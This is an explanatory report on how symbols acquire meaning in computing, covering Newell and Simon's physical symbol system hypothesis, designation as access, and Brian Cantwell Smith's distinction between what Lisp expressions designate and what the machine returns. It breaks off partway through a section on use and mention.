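# How symbols get their meanings in computational systems: designation, interpretation and compositionality

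## Symbols, expressions and the different senses of "interpretation"

In computer science and the study of mind, a symbol is a unit, such as a word, numeral or memory address, that a system can tell apart from other units and use as part of something larger. Programs store these units, join them and replace some with others, and people ordinarily take them to stand for things such as a bank balance, a street or a position in chess. For about half a century, philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have disagreed about what it means for a unit inside a machine to stand for something, and whether it must do so to count as a symbol. Some of the disagreement is only about words, and much of that arises because "interpretation" has several senses.

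Suppose someone types the line `(+ 2 3)` into a computer running Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy created in 1959–60. Lisp puts the operation first, so the line asks for the sum of 2 and 3, and the computer prints 5. Ordinary talk slides between four different things here:

- the marks on the screen, seven characters if one counts the spaces;
- the structure that Lisp builds in memory from those marks;
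- the number five, which has no location and is not in the computer at all;
- the machine's act of adding, an event in its circuits that takes a little time.

The *3-LISP Primer* (1984), a course handout on a dialect of Lisp that the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed, distinguishes between marks, the internal structures they correspond to, and the numbers they stand for. The processor turns marks into internal structures, works on the structures, and turns the result back into marks. Different marks can correspond to the same structure, as 16 and the Roman XVI both correspond to a single internal numeral. The processor has no access to numbers because it is a finite physical device. If it returns 5, that 5 is another mark, and getting from the mark to the number five takes a further step.

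### Types, tokens and expressions

The line `(+ 2 2)` contains one numeral, 2, which occurs twice. The numeral is a type, and each occurrence is a token. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named this distinction in 1906, using the word "the", which appears about twenty times on a printed page even though English has only one such word. Liebesman's 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Types and Tokens*, gives the example of a parent's note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which has four word tokens and two word types.

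Two tokens can belong to the same type without having similar shapes. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, gives the example of fancy chess sets in which every pawn is a different figurine. They are all pawns because the rules allow them all the same moves. Similarly, 3-LISP ignores the difference between capital and small letters, so its processor treats `LAMBDA` and `lambda` as the same identifier. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, makes the more general point that a symbol can be defined, without mentioning patterns, as a set of tokens that are indistinct from each other and distinct from the tokens in any other set. On this definition, which tokens belong together depends on the system that handles them.

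An expression, also called a symbol structure, consists of tokens joined by some relation, such as order on a line or a link in memory. Syntax is the study of the shapes and arrangements of expressions, including any rules that depend only on shape and arrangement. For example, Lisp's rule that the operation comes first is part of its syntax. Semantics is the study of how expressions relate to what they stand for.

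In *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982), Smith described semantics as the study of a relation between two domains, one syntactic and one semantic, and added that the same item can fall on either side. In the Lisp example, the structure in memory is what the marks on the screen lead to, and it also stands for five. Smith noted that not every relation of this form is semantic. The relation between people and their grandmothers has this form, but nobody thinks that a person means their grandmother. He did not try to settle what further condition would rule it out, and much of the later argument is about that condition.

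The term "cognitive architecture" comes from psychology. The machinery that handles `(+ 2 3)` stays the same when someone types a different line, and many researchers suppose that minds are similar, with beliefs and goals that change and an underlying base that doesn't. A cognitive architecture is a model of that base or, in Rosenbloom's definition, of the fixed structures and processes that yield a mind. Two examples are Soar, which the computer scientist Allen Newell helped to develop, and Rosenbloom's Sigma.

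### Three things that people call interpretation

For a logician, an interpretation is a function that assigns objects to symbols and, through them, to whole expressions. If 2 stands for two, 3 for three and + for addition, then `(+ 2 3)` stands for five. Nothing in the string forces that choice. If + stands for multiplication instead, the same string stands for six. The computer still prints 5, which looks like an error only under this second assignment. Such a function is a mathematical object. It exists without anyone having to do anything, and no event occurs when it pairs a string with a number. Smith reports wide agreement that what a machine does with its symbols doesn't single out one such function either.

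For a computer scientist, interpretation is an event. *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021) quotes Newell's 1980 definition: the system accepts an expression that designates a process, and then performs the process. In this sense, a computer interprets `(+ 2 3)` when it adds 2 and 3. Programmers call a program that does this an interpreter. Haugeland explains that manufacturers write interpreters so that a machine that is cheap to build can imitate one that is convenient to program. Smith warned readers to distinguish the logician's function sharply from this kind of interpreter, which he called "a different beast altogether".

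"Interpretation" can also mean a person's taking the parts of a device to stand for something. Smith thought that this distinguishes computers from other machines. He argued that a calculator is a computer because people understand how it works by taking its parts to stand for numbers and functions, so that one part divides and another holds the sum. A car is not a computer, because people explain it in terms of gas pressure, pistons and torque, without having to read anything as a sign. Smith's lecture notes *The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984) add the case of an electronic fuel-injection circuit. People usually explain the circuit by treating its voltages as representing throttle opening and load pressure, but they can also explain it in terms of transistor thresholds. Smith left it as a borderline case, along with the thermostat, because anyone who understands these devices can switch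 between the two explanations at will.

An observer who reads a system's symbols uses an interpretation function of the kind found in logic. But many such functions would fit, and the choice among them depends on the observer.

From here on, this report uses "interpretation" only in the computer scientist's sense, to mean carrying out a process that an expression designates. It calls the logician's function a "semantic mapping" and the meaning an onlooker supplies an "observer's reading".

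Without separate names for these senses, people can easily end up arguing only about the word. In the sense just adopted, computers interpret their symbols every time a Lisp program runs. In the philosopher John Searle's well-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room, he runs by hand the steps of a program for understanding Chinese and still doesn't understand a word of it. Searle carries out every instruction, so he interprets the program as well as any machine could, but he doesn't grasp what the Chinese characters stand for. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show that computers can't interpret in the sense used here. Whether carrying out instructions could ever amount to grasping what symbols stand for is a real question, but people can't address it while they use one word for both.

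Even careful writers confuse the senses of "interpretation". Augusto says that a symbol "stands for" something through designation and interpretation together, and shortly afterwards gives Newell's definition of interpretation as performing a process, which is not a way of standing for anything. Smith listed "interpretation" with "reference", "memory" and "value" among the technical terms whose meanings differ between computer science and neighbouring fields. He wished that the fields would agree on one vocabulary, but they have not.

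### Logic as a game with meaningless tokens

The modern theory of symbol manipulation began by setting meaning aside. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, traces their idea of a symbol system to the efforts of Gottlob Frege, and of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, to put mathematics on a logical footing. They say this work led to a view of logic as a "symbol game" played with meaningless tokens according to purely syntactic rules.

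This history is a little awkward, because Frege counted the formalists (mathematicians who compared arithmetic to a game) as his opponents, and he may have been unfair to them. Johannes Thomae likened numerals to chess pieces, and Frege took him to be talking about physical marks on paper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Alan Weir now regards this as a misreading, which he says he repeated in earlier versions of the entry. Thomae wrote in 1906 that numerals have no content in the game of calculation *beyond what the rules give them*, which is a much weaker claim than that they have none. A bishop in chess, for example, doesn't stand for anything, but the rules give it content by determining how it moves.

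Haugeland gives the clearest modern version of the game picture. To define a formal system, one specifies what the tokens are, how they start out and which moves are legal. Nothing else matters, including what the tokens are made of. His example is peg solitaire, played on a cross-shaped board of 33 holes with a peg in every hole but the middle one. A player jumps one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and removes the peg that was jumped, until a single peg remains in the centre. A second game uses two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. All the dominoes except D4 start in one basket. A move switches three consecutive dominoes, such as D2, D3 and D4, to the opposite baskets, and is legal only if the middle domino and one other are in the starting basket and the third is not. The two games look different, but they match position for position and move for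 move, because the letters and numerals are coordinates on the solitaire board and a domino in the starting basket corresponds to a peg in its hole.

Haugeland says that games, logic and mathematics are equally meaningless when considered purely as formal systems. A computer is an *automatic* formal system, a device that makes the moves by itself.

Arithmetic can work the same way. Augusto works through a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s) that adds two and three. Its tape is divided into squares and holds two strokes, a blank and three strokes. The machine moves right across the first two strokes, writes a stroke over the blank, and continues to the blank at the far end. It then moves back one square and erases the last stroke. After eight steps, the tape holds five strokes in a row. The rules mention strokes, blanks, left, right and the machine's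 internal states, but not numbers.

And yet five strokes is the right answer. If the rules depend only on shape, where does meaning come in?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports Haugeland's motto that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. This is sound as engineering, because designers choose rules under which the output marks stand for the right thing whenever the input marks do. An adding machine works because its designers chose such rules. The motto explains how meanings stay consistent with the machine's operations once the marks have meanings, but not how the marks got them. Searle replies that rules of this kind can never supply meanings, since syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it.

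Smith argued in the 1984 lecture that to treat a symbol formally is to treat it by its shape and not by its reference, so the symbol must have a reference to set aside. Eggplants have shapes, but nobody can treat an eggplant formally, because nobody takes it for a sign. He thought Haugeland's definition was too broad for the same reason. A Tinker Toy crane has discrete parts that fit together in a fixed number of ways, and one can easily write down rules for it, but it would be odd to say that the crane computes where to drop its load.

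The eggplant example seems to be a fair objection to the view that formality alone makes something a symbol. But if being a computer depends on meaning, then using computers to explain meaning is circular, at least until there is an independent theory of meaning. Smith saw this and told students who worried about it that they were "absolutely right".

### Four accounts and four disputes

Newell and Simon define designation in terms of access. An expression designates a thing if, given the expression, the system can affect the thing or behave in a way that depends on it. Their physical symbol system hypothesis builds on this definition and holds that a system of such symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Smith separates what an expression stands for from what the machine returns when it processes the expression, and holds that a full account needs both.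 For Rosenbloom, a symbol is only an atom or placeholder, distinct from other atoms and not divisible into them, and it need not designate anything. Others hold that no arrangement of internal parts is enough to give symbols meaning, and that symbols need grounding, a connection to the world that does not depend on an outside reader.

These accounts part ways over four questions.

- Is access to a thing enough to refer to it? A memory address gives a program access to a cell, but people refer to T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965, without being able to do anything to him.
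- Must the meaning of an expression come from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine? The principle that it must, known as compositionality, works well for `(+ 2 3)`. It has a harder time when processing one part of an expression changes what another part stands for.
- Do symbols need quantities attached to them, such as probabilities or levels of activation, that affect how a system processes them?
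- Do neural networks contain symbols? Rosenbloom counts even a single node as one, whereas an older view finds symbols, if anywhere, only in patterns across many nodes.

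## Newell and Simon: a symbol designates what it gives access to

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had worked together on artificial intelligence and human psychology for about twenty years when they received the Turing Award in 1975. They used half of the award lecture to explain what a symbol is. They regarded their explanation as a scientific proposition about nature, not merely a choice of definition, and thought computer scientists had reached it slowly, by building machines and programs and seeing how they behaved.

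For Newell and Simon, symbols are physical patterns, and physical relations join them into expressions. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. A symbol must also lead to something beyond itself. The pegs in peg solitaire don't, although the game comes close to fitting the rest of the description, since its board holds patterns and its moves change them.

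Newell and Simon call access "the essence of designation". A symbol gives a program access to an object by enabling the program either to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. For instance, a program can use a file's name to erase the file. A shop's program can't use a customer's date of birth to change the customer's age, but it can use the date to refuse to sell wine to a customer who is too young.

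Interpretation is a special case of designation. An expression can designate a process in the same way that it designates an object, and a system can interpret the expression if it is also able to run that process. For example, a bakery's scheduling program may contain a description of how the oven bakes a loaf and use it to plan the morning, but the program cannot interpret the description because it cannot bake.

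### An address and a procedure in a small memory

Suppose a machine's memory is a row of numbered cells. Each cell has room for some contents and for a link, which is the number of the cell that comes next.

| Cell | Contents | Link | What the programmer had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | "is on" |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | block A |
| 3 | 30 | none | block B |
| 10 | ON | none | the name of the relation |
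| 20 | RED | none | the colour of block A |
| 30 | GREEN | none | the colour of block B |
| 40 | THIRD 1 | 41 | take the third item of the list that starts at cell 1 |
| 41 | FOLLOW | 42 | go to the cell with that number and take its contents |
| 42 | PRINT | none | print the result |
| 50 | 40 | none | the procedure that starts at cell 40 |

Cells 1 to 3 hold the expression for "block A is on block B", with the relation first, as in Lisp. Cell 3 contains 30, and if the machine goes to cell 30 it finds GREEN, which is all this memory holds about block B. The symbol 30 therefore designates the record in cell 30. If the memory also held an expression for "block B is on the table", that expression would contain a second token of 30. Both tokens would lead to the same record, so a program would have to correct a wrong colour only once.

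Now someone tells the machine to run the procedure that cell 50 designates. Cell 50 contains 40, so the machine goes to cell 40 and carries out the instruction there by starting at cell 1, following the links to cell 3 and taking the 30. The instruction in cell 41 sends the machine to cell 30, where it takes GREEN, and the instruction in cell 42 makes it print GREEN. If cell 30 had held BLUE, the machine would have printed BLUE.

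The 40 in cell 50 and the 30 in cell 3 are both addresses, and the machine gets from each one to its target in the same way. It then prints GREEN but executes THIRD 1, which makes the second case interpretation.

Real computers work on the same plan with simpler instructions. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) describe the cycle in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*. A register (a small, fast store in the processor) holds the address of the next instruction. The machine fetches that instruction and decodes it. One part of the instruction selects a basic operation, such as addition, and the other part is the address of a cell whose contents the operation will use. The machine performs the operation and fetches the next instruction. It therefore uses addresses to find both its instructions and what they work on.

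The last column of the table is an observer's reading. Someone else could take the same cells to describe a red cup on a green saucer, and the machine would run exactly as before. But reading 30 differently would not make it lead to cell 20. The main attraction of the account is that when a symbol stands for something else in memory, the relation between them is a physical fact about the machine and doesn't depend on an observer.

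### What else a symbol system needs

Designation and interpretation aren't enough on their own. Newell and Simon add five conditions, which they had space only to mention:

1. A symbol can designate any expression whatsoever, and nothing fixes in advance which one.
2. For every process that the machine can carry out, there is an expression that designates it.
3. The machine can build any expression, and can change an existing one however it likes.
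4. An expression lasts until something explicitly modifies or deletes it.
5. There is essentially no limit on how many expressions the machine can hold.

The programmer can choose freely only what single symbols designate. Block B's record could have gone in cell 77, with 77 written in cell 3, and the procedure would still print GREEN. But once the programmer has decided where the records are, nobody can choose what the whole expression designates. With 10, 20 and 30 in that order, it designates A's being on B. If the contents of cells 2 and 3 are exchanged, it designates B's being on A, and the procedure prints RED. As Newell and Simon put it, the tokens and their mutual relations determine what a complex expression designates. Similarly, English speakers might have used "dog" for cats, but given the words as they are, no one can choose what "the dog bit the postman" means. Newell and Simon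 don't explain how the relations help determine what an expression designates.

A system that has an expression for every process and can create any expression can write its own programs. A procedure in the small memory could put new instructions into cells 60 to 65 and then run them. Newell and colleagues describe this as a loop in which operations build expressions, and the system interprets some of those expressions as further operations, which build more. They hold that, with enough memory and symbols, the loop is sufficient for indefinitely flexible behaviour. It also makes a physical symbol system a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation that any other machine can.

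These demands exclude many systems, including a thermostat, which can't make new expressions and has no expression for its own switching. One could still argue that the thermostat has access to the temperature through its metal strip, which bends as the room warms and so controls when the heater switches on and off. The exclusion matters because, as *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports, the computer scientists Touretzky and Pomerleau complained that some researchers emptied the concept of a symbol by counting *anything* that designates as one.

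Newell and colleagues also argue that a system should be able to modify its expressions independently of each other, because the world varies in many ways at once and most of these variations don't depend on each other. If recording block A as red forced a memory to record block B as red too, the memory would be useful only in a world where the two blocks always matched. In any other world, programs would have to work around that constraint.

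No real system has unbounded memory, and people forget things without explicitly deleting them. Newell and colleagues argued in 1989 that falling short of universality needn't do much harm, since all resources are finite, "but so is the organism's sojourn on earth". They also admitted that there is no theory of approximate universality, so it is unclear how far short a brain could fall and still count as a physical symbol system.

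### From Turing machines to Lisp

Newell and Simon thought that the concept had developed in stages between the 1930s and 1956. Logicians had learned to treat proof as a game with meaningless tokens. Claude Shannon's information theory also left out meaning, which led some commentators to try to rename it "the theory of selective information". The later stages brought back meaning, or at least the physical relation that Newell and Simon thought underlay it.

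Turing contributed half of interpretation by showing that a machine can run from a description. An ordinary Turing machine has its rules built in. A universal Turing machine, as Augusto explains, takes an encoding of another Turing machine together with that machine's input, and gives the output that machine would have given. But nothing on the tape designates anything, at least on the surface. In Newell and Simon's account, theorists regarded the data as inert strings of zeroes and ones and wanted the control unit to be as small as possible. As far as Newell and Simon could tell, nobody had explored adding new states to the control unit during a run, or putting most of a system's knowledge there.

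The other half came in the mid-1940s with the stored program. Engineers began to keep programs in the same memory as data, so a machine could carry out instructions it found among its own data, and one program could alter another. The idea was already implicit in Turing's work, since a universal machine has the description of the machine it simulates on the same tape as the data. Newell and Simon say it became practical only when memories were large enough to hold real programs. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had only twenty registers.

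List processing followed in 1956, and Newell and Simon credit it with introducing designation. A list held addresses that gave access to other lists, which held further addresses. Newell and Simon recall that colleagues kept asking where the data were, meaning which list finally held the bits that made up the content, and "found it strange that there were no such bits". Someone who looked in cells 1 to 3 for a fact about blocks would be puzzled in the same way, because the cells contain only 10, 20 and 30. In a full list-processing system, RED might also be an address, leading to a list of everything the program stored about red.

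Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw put these ideas into a programming language, IPL. Augusto says its operations included finding or erasing an attribute and locating the next symbol in a list. They used it to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved most of the sixty or so theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Nobody can tell in advance how many expressions a program will create when it searches for proofs, or how long they will be. Newell and Simon say that lists gave the program a memory whose structure could grow and change, whereas people had previously thought of a computer's memory as a fixed structure with changeable contents.

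The memory address was the physical model for designation. Weizenbaum (1962), in *Knotted List Structures*, described a similar system in which each symbol has a pointer to its successor, and remarked that such a link "is simply an address of a cell in memory". Each symbol also has a tag that can mark the symbol itself as a pointer to another item. A tag or something like it is necessary because the address 30 stored in cell 3 looks the same as the number 30.

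Newell and Simon acknowledge that programmers had used addresses long before 1956. On some machines with drum memories, each instruction already included the address of the next one. But Newell and Simon claim that list processing changed how people understood computation, because they could now think of an address as more than a way of getting at data, and of a whole computation as made of symbols that designate other symbol structures. Newell and Simon took part in the history they describe, and their account culminates in their own work. The citation for their award calls them "apparently the inventors of list processing". Another historian might put the turning point at the stored program, since its instructions already had to give the addresses of their data.

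McCarthy's Lisp then made the idea abstract. A Lisp programmer writes `(ON A B)` without having to think about cell numbers, and McCarthy's expressions form a mathematical system that Newell and Simon describe as equivalent to the other universal schemes of computation. They saw a "truly brotherly" kinship between Lisp and their own definition, though Smith later objected that Lisp confuses what an expression stands for with what the machine returns. Port's *‘Physical Symbol Systems’ and Human Cognition* quotes Newell's complaint that researchers explained Lisp's popularity by its convenience and gave too little weight to how close it is to a pure symbol system.

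### Designation relative to a process

Newell set out the theory in detail in a 1979 talk at the first meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. The resulting paper, *Physical symbol systems* (1980), contains a new definition of designation, which Augusto quotes. One thing, X, designates another, Y, *relative to a process P* if what P does with X as its input depends on Y.

The 1976 definition mentions only the system as a whole. Let X be the list in cells 1 to 3 and Y the record in cell 30. Relative to the procedure that prints a colour, X designates Y, because changing GREEN to BLUE in cell 30 changes what the procedure prints. A procedure that added up the numbers in X would get 60 whatever was in cell 30, so relative to that procedure X does not designate Y. Once the definition includes a process, what a symbol designates depends on which process uses it.

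This definition suits computers, where the same string of bits may be an address to one program and a number to another. It is stranger when applied to words, because people usually suppose that "Paris" stands for Paris whether someone is booking a train there or counting the letters in the name.

Addresses give a processor access only to memory cells, not to objects in the world such as wooden blocks. Newell argued that this limited kind of access nevertheless supports designation in general, a step he called "the great magic". In his argument, which Augusto quotes, a system creates an expression that depends in some way on an entity. Later, a process takes the expression as input and behaves according to what the expression records. The behavior of the process therefore depends on the entity, so the expression designates the entity.

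Suppose the small machine has a camera pointed at a green block, and a program writes GREEN into cell 30. An hour later, the procedure prints GREEN. If the block had been yellow, it would have printed YELLOW. The output depends on the block through a causal chain that runs from the paint to the camera, then to cell 30, then to the printer. The machine never needs to touch the block, or even to be near it when it prints. Augusto reports that Newell saw this as a kind of action at a distance.

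The camera also makes it harder to interpret the cells arbitrarily. Without it, the table could describe a red cup on a green saucer as well as it describes two blocks. The camera makes the contents of cell 30 depend on a particular block, not on any saucer. A programmer who looks at the block and types in its colour creates the same dependence. If the programmer invented the blocks, the record can be traced back only to the programmer, because there is no block for it to depend on.

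If someone paints the block blue during the hour, the machine will still print GREEN. This is consistent with Newell's account, which requires only that the expression depended on the entity when the system created it. But it shows how little "access" requires by this stage, since the machine can't inspect the block or act on it and has only an old record that the block helped to cause. Critics object that access, even in this generous sense, is not reference.

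Augusto also connects designation with universality. One machine can simulate another only if it has symbols that designate the other machine, so designation lets a machine behave like something it is not.

### Representation as a job for the whole system

By 1989 Newell was describing symbols more narrowly. He and his colleagues described symbol tokens as patterns in a memory structure that provide access to *distal* structures, meaning structures elsewhere in memory. In a standard computer, a symbol is a memory address, and a token of it is a particular string of bits that the machine can send to the register controlling which memory cell it reads.

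Newell and Simon explain why a thinking system needs symbols. A computation happens at some physical place, and the system can't assemble everything the computation will use there beforehand, because it would have to do the computation first to know exactly what it needs. So it must be able to fetch more as it goes along. This requires a pattern that gives access to structures stored elsewhere, and a way of bringing what it finds back to where the computation is happening.

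Newell and Simon say the path may involve a search of the memory instead of a numbered address. A system could get from the name "block B" to the right record by looking for a record that contains that name. This makes the account easier to apply to people, since it requires only that one pattern can bring back another stored elsewhere, not that the brain has numbered cells.

Newell and colleagues list memory, symbols, operations and interpretation as the functions that make up a symbol system, and they say that none of these, "not even symbols", is the function of representing the external world. Symbols provide a kind of representation inside the system. Representing the world is "a function of the computational system as a whole", and the architecture supports that function without providing it.

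They separate two levels of description. The knowledge level describes a person as having goals and using what they know about the world to pursue them. The symbol level describes the expressions and operations that make this possible. For example, "It knows that block B is green" is a knowledge-level description of a machine, while "Cell 3 contains 30, and cell 30 contains GREEN" is a symbol-level description and isn't yet about blocks. To get from the second description to the first, one has to bring in the camera, the programs that keep the record up to date, and whatever the machine does because block B is green.

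For the same reason, they treat a symbol system as one component of a larger system with senses and limbs. The world keeps changing while the symbol system works, so the larger system needs buffers, which hold incoming information until the symbol system can take it, and interrupts, which make the symbol system switch to a more urgent task. The larger system also has to keep learning, because it can't start with all the knowledge it will need about a changing environment.

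This seems to improve on the 1976 definition, which used "access" for both a memory cell and a wooden block. A machine reaches the cell by a mechanism that any engineer can trace, but it reaches the block, if at all, through cameras, records and programs. The 1989 version limits the theory of symbols to the first, clearer kind of access. As a result, the theory no longer covers how symbols come to be about the world. For that, Newell and colleagues refer readers to another chapter of the same book, by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

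### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon use these definitions to support their hypothesis, according to which physical symbol systems are both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. General intelligent action has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

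They present this as an empirical hypothesis, which could be false, and compare it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease. Such laws are short and vague about details, but researchers across a whole science use them to decide what to look for. The comparison with germ theory is a little awkward. Newell and Simon note that germ theory is no less important because many diseases have other causes, but a single intelligent system that wasn't a symbol system would refute the claim that being one is *necessary* for intelligence.

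In *Physical symbol systems*, Newell added the empirical claim that his definition of "symbol" includes the symbols people use every day. This was a hypothesis because he had defined the word by its role in this kind of system. Pointing out that people ordinarily mean something else by "symbol" therefore doesn't refute him, though he does need evidence that human symbols work this way. In the passages that Port reproduces, Newell puts the hypothesis in grander terms, saying that humans are physical symbol systems and that by virtue of this "mind enters into the physical universe".

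The hypothesis makes a much stronger claim in saying that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence than in saying that they are sufficient. A physical symbol system is universal, so if any computer program could be generally intelligent, a large enough symbol system could run that program, leaving speed aside. Anyone who thinks that intelligence is a matter of computation should therefore accept sufficiency. Universality doesn't support necessity, though. Newell and colleagues list many other formalisms that are exactly as flexible as symbol systems, including the simple neural networks that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described. They say they prefer the symbol-system version because it has proved useful in discussing human cognition. They also say that the extent to which all architectures must be symbolic is "a matter of contention", which is more cautious than the 1976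 lecture.

#### Evidence that symbol systems are sufficient

The evidence for sufficiency came from writing programs. Newell and Simon describe the method as choosing a task that calls for intelligence and then building a program that can do it. By 1975 researchers had done this scores, perhaps hundreds, of times, for puzzles, games, scheduling, language, vision and the design of objects.

These programs use designation directly when they solve problems. Newell and Simon say that stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating an expression that passes the test. For the equation AX + B = CX + D, a solution is an expression of the form X = E that makes the equation true. An unintelligent generator would try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the form X = E, finds the CX on the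 right and subtracts it from both sides. It then subtracts B and divides by A − C. Each step changes the last expression to produce a new one, and the program uses the remaining differences to choose what to change next.

Newell and Simon acknowledged that the record was mixed. For early chess programs, playing legally was an achievement, but within ten or fifteen years some could compete with serious amateurs. Few programs in any field performed like experts. The two best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's draughts program and DENDRAL, which worked in chemistry. Programs that had to see, understand speech or move about were far below human level.

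Newell and Simon also describe a puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes. A program could spend more or less forever trying all the arrangements. A person may notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and the task is impossible. The hard part is thinking of the problem in terms of colours at all, and Newell and Simon said that how a program might discover such a representation was largely unexplored.

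So in 1975 the case for sufficiency was an extrapolation from a growing list of separate successes. Newell and Simon wrote that if the hypothesis had limits, "they have not yet become apparent". That was optimistic, given how much programs still couldn't do, but it was a reasonable bet.

#### Evidence that symbol systems are necessary

Newell and Simon relied on psychology to support the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system. Humans are the generally intelligent systems we know best, so they asked whether human thought could be explained as the working of a symbol system. Psychologists asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and programmers wrote programs that went through similar steps. Newell and Simon say that many of the mechanisms in their General Problem Solver came from careful analysis of transcripts of people thinking aloud.

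In one of Newell and Simon's tasks, which Augusto describes, an engineering student transformed logical formulas using given rules of inference. The premises were that if R is true then P is false, and that if R is false then Q is true. The goal was to show that P can't be true while Q is false. The General Problem Solver worked on the same task by finding differences between its current formula and the goal formula, and applying rules to reduce them. Newell and Simon took the similarity between the program's steps and the student's as evidence that people do something similar. By 1975, they said, such models dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory.

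These results support a claim about some human thinking, mostly the deliberate kind that people can report while they do it. Formal logic is also a favourable test case, because the task consists of changing strings of symbols by rule. A program that matches a student's steps in a logic problem is much weaker evidence about how the same student recognises a face.

Newell and Simon also argued that their hypothesis had no serious competitors. They considered behaviourism, which explains behaviour by stimulus and response, and Gestalt psychology, which emphasises how the mind organises wholes. They said that nobody had shown that the mechanisms of either theory could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, and that both theories were vague enough to be easily restated as theories of information processing. The second point weakens their case somewhat, because if almost any theory of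 the mind can be restated as a theory of symbols, being able to describe the mind that way means less.

An argument from a lack of competitors also depends on when one makes it. Rosenbloom quotes Newell as saying that symbolic programs had far outstripped other attempts to build intelligent mechanisms, among which Newell included work on neural networks. But *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a survey of neuroscience and AI, describes a shift towards modelling intelligence as emerging from neural computation, and says that researchers are beginning to consider large language models, which are neural networks, as possible models of human cognition. Newell and Simon's argument therefore no longer supports the claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, unless these networks turn out to be symbol systems themselves.

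## Smith: what an expression stands for differs from what the machine returns

Newell and Simon explain what a symbol stands for by what a machine can do with it. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) held instead that what an expression stands for and what a machine does with it are separate facts, and that a language designer should start from what expressions stand for. His main example was Lisp. When someone types `(+ 2 3)` and Lisp prints 5, programmers say that Lisp has *evaluated* the expression and that 5 is its value. Smith thought this wording confused the numeral with the number.

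This distinction mattered to Smith because he wanted to build programs that could examine and change their own workings, an ability he called reflection. Such a program has to handle both numbers and the numerals in its own memory, and it will go wrong if its language doesn't distinguish them.

### Three relations

Smith, in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), used three relations to describe what happens between a question and its answer:

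- Θ (theta) leads from written notation to a structure inside the machine. It takes the marks `(+ 2 3)` to the structure that Lisp builds from them.
- Φ (phi) leads from an internal structure to what it designates, in this case the number five.
- Ψ (psi) leads from an internal structure to the structure that the machine returns after processing it, in this case the numeral 5.

Φ is the semantic mapping that people have in mind when they use the language. Smith chose the letters Φ and Ψ to suggest philosophy, which studies how thoughts relate to the world, and psychology, which studies what goes on inside the head.

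Lisp prints an answer by running Θ backwards, from structure to marks. So if a user types n, the screen shows Θ⁻¹(Ψ(Θ(n))). Φ doesn't appear in this formula because the exchange doesn't involve the number five.

The thesis also applies the scheme to conversation, assuming that people think in an internal language. Suppose someone says "a composer who died in 1750" and a friend replies "J. S. Bach". The friend's mind has gone from one internal structure to another that designates the same man, so here Ψ preserves designation. If someone instead says "the pseudonym of Samuel Clemens" and the friend replies "Mark Twain", the reply is the very name that the phrase designates, whereas no reply could produce Bach himself.

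Lisp does both of these things, and Smith thought that this was what was wrong with it.

### What Lisp returns

The following cases come from Smith's two works. An atom is a Lisp structure that serves as a single name. An apostrophe quotes whatever follows it, `EQ` tests whether two things are the same, and `CAR` selects the first half of a pair.

| Expression | What it designates (Φ) | What Lisp returns (Ψ) |
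|---|---|---|
| `5` | the number five | the numeral 5 |
| `(+ 2 3)` | the number five | the numeral 5 |
| `(EQ 'A 'B)` | falsity | `NIL`, Lisp's sign for falsity |
| `'A` | the atom A | the atom A |
| `(CAR '(A . B))` | the atom A | the atom A |

Numbers and truth values are not in the machine, so when an expression designates one of them, Lisp can return only another sign for it. But when an expression designates the atom A, which is in the machine, Lisp returns A itself.

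Smith stated the pattern as a rule about any structure S:

> If Φ(S) is a structure inside the machine, then Ψ(S) = Φ(S). Otherwise, Φ(Ψ(S)) = Φ(S).

To *de-reference* a sign is to go from the sign to what it stands for. Lisp de-references an expression whenever it can, and otherwise returns something that stands for the same thing. Smith called this the evaluation theorem and held that it was true of every Lisp then in use. The thesis leaves the details of the proof to the reader but outlines its two steps, which are to check that each built-in operation obeys the rule and then that anything built from those operations does too.

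The rule depends on Smith's view of quotation. He holds that the apostrophe makes a name for what follows it, as quotation marks do in English. "Boston" in quotation marks names a six-letter word, and `'A` names the atom `A`. Programmers usually explain the apostrophe as an instruction to hold off evaluating what follows.

### How evaluation crosses levels

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Saying that Boston is cold uses the word to talk about a city, while saying that "Boston" has six letters mentions the word itself. An expression about a city and an expression about the city's name are at different levels, and moving between them without marking the change causes problems in a system.

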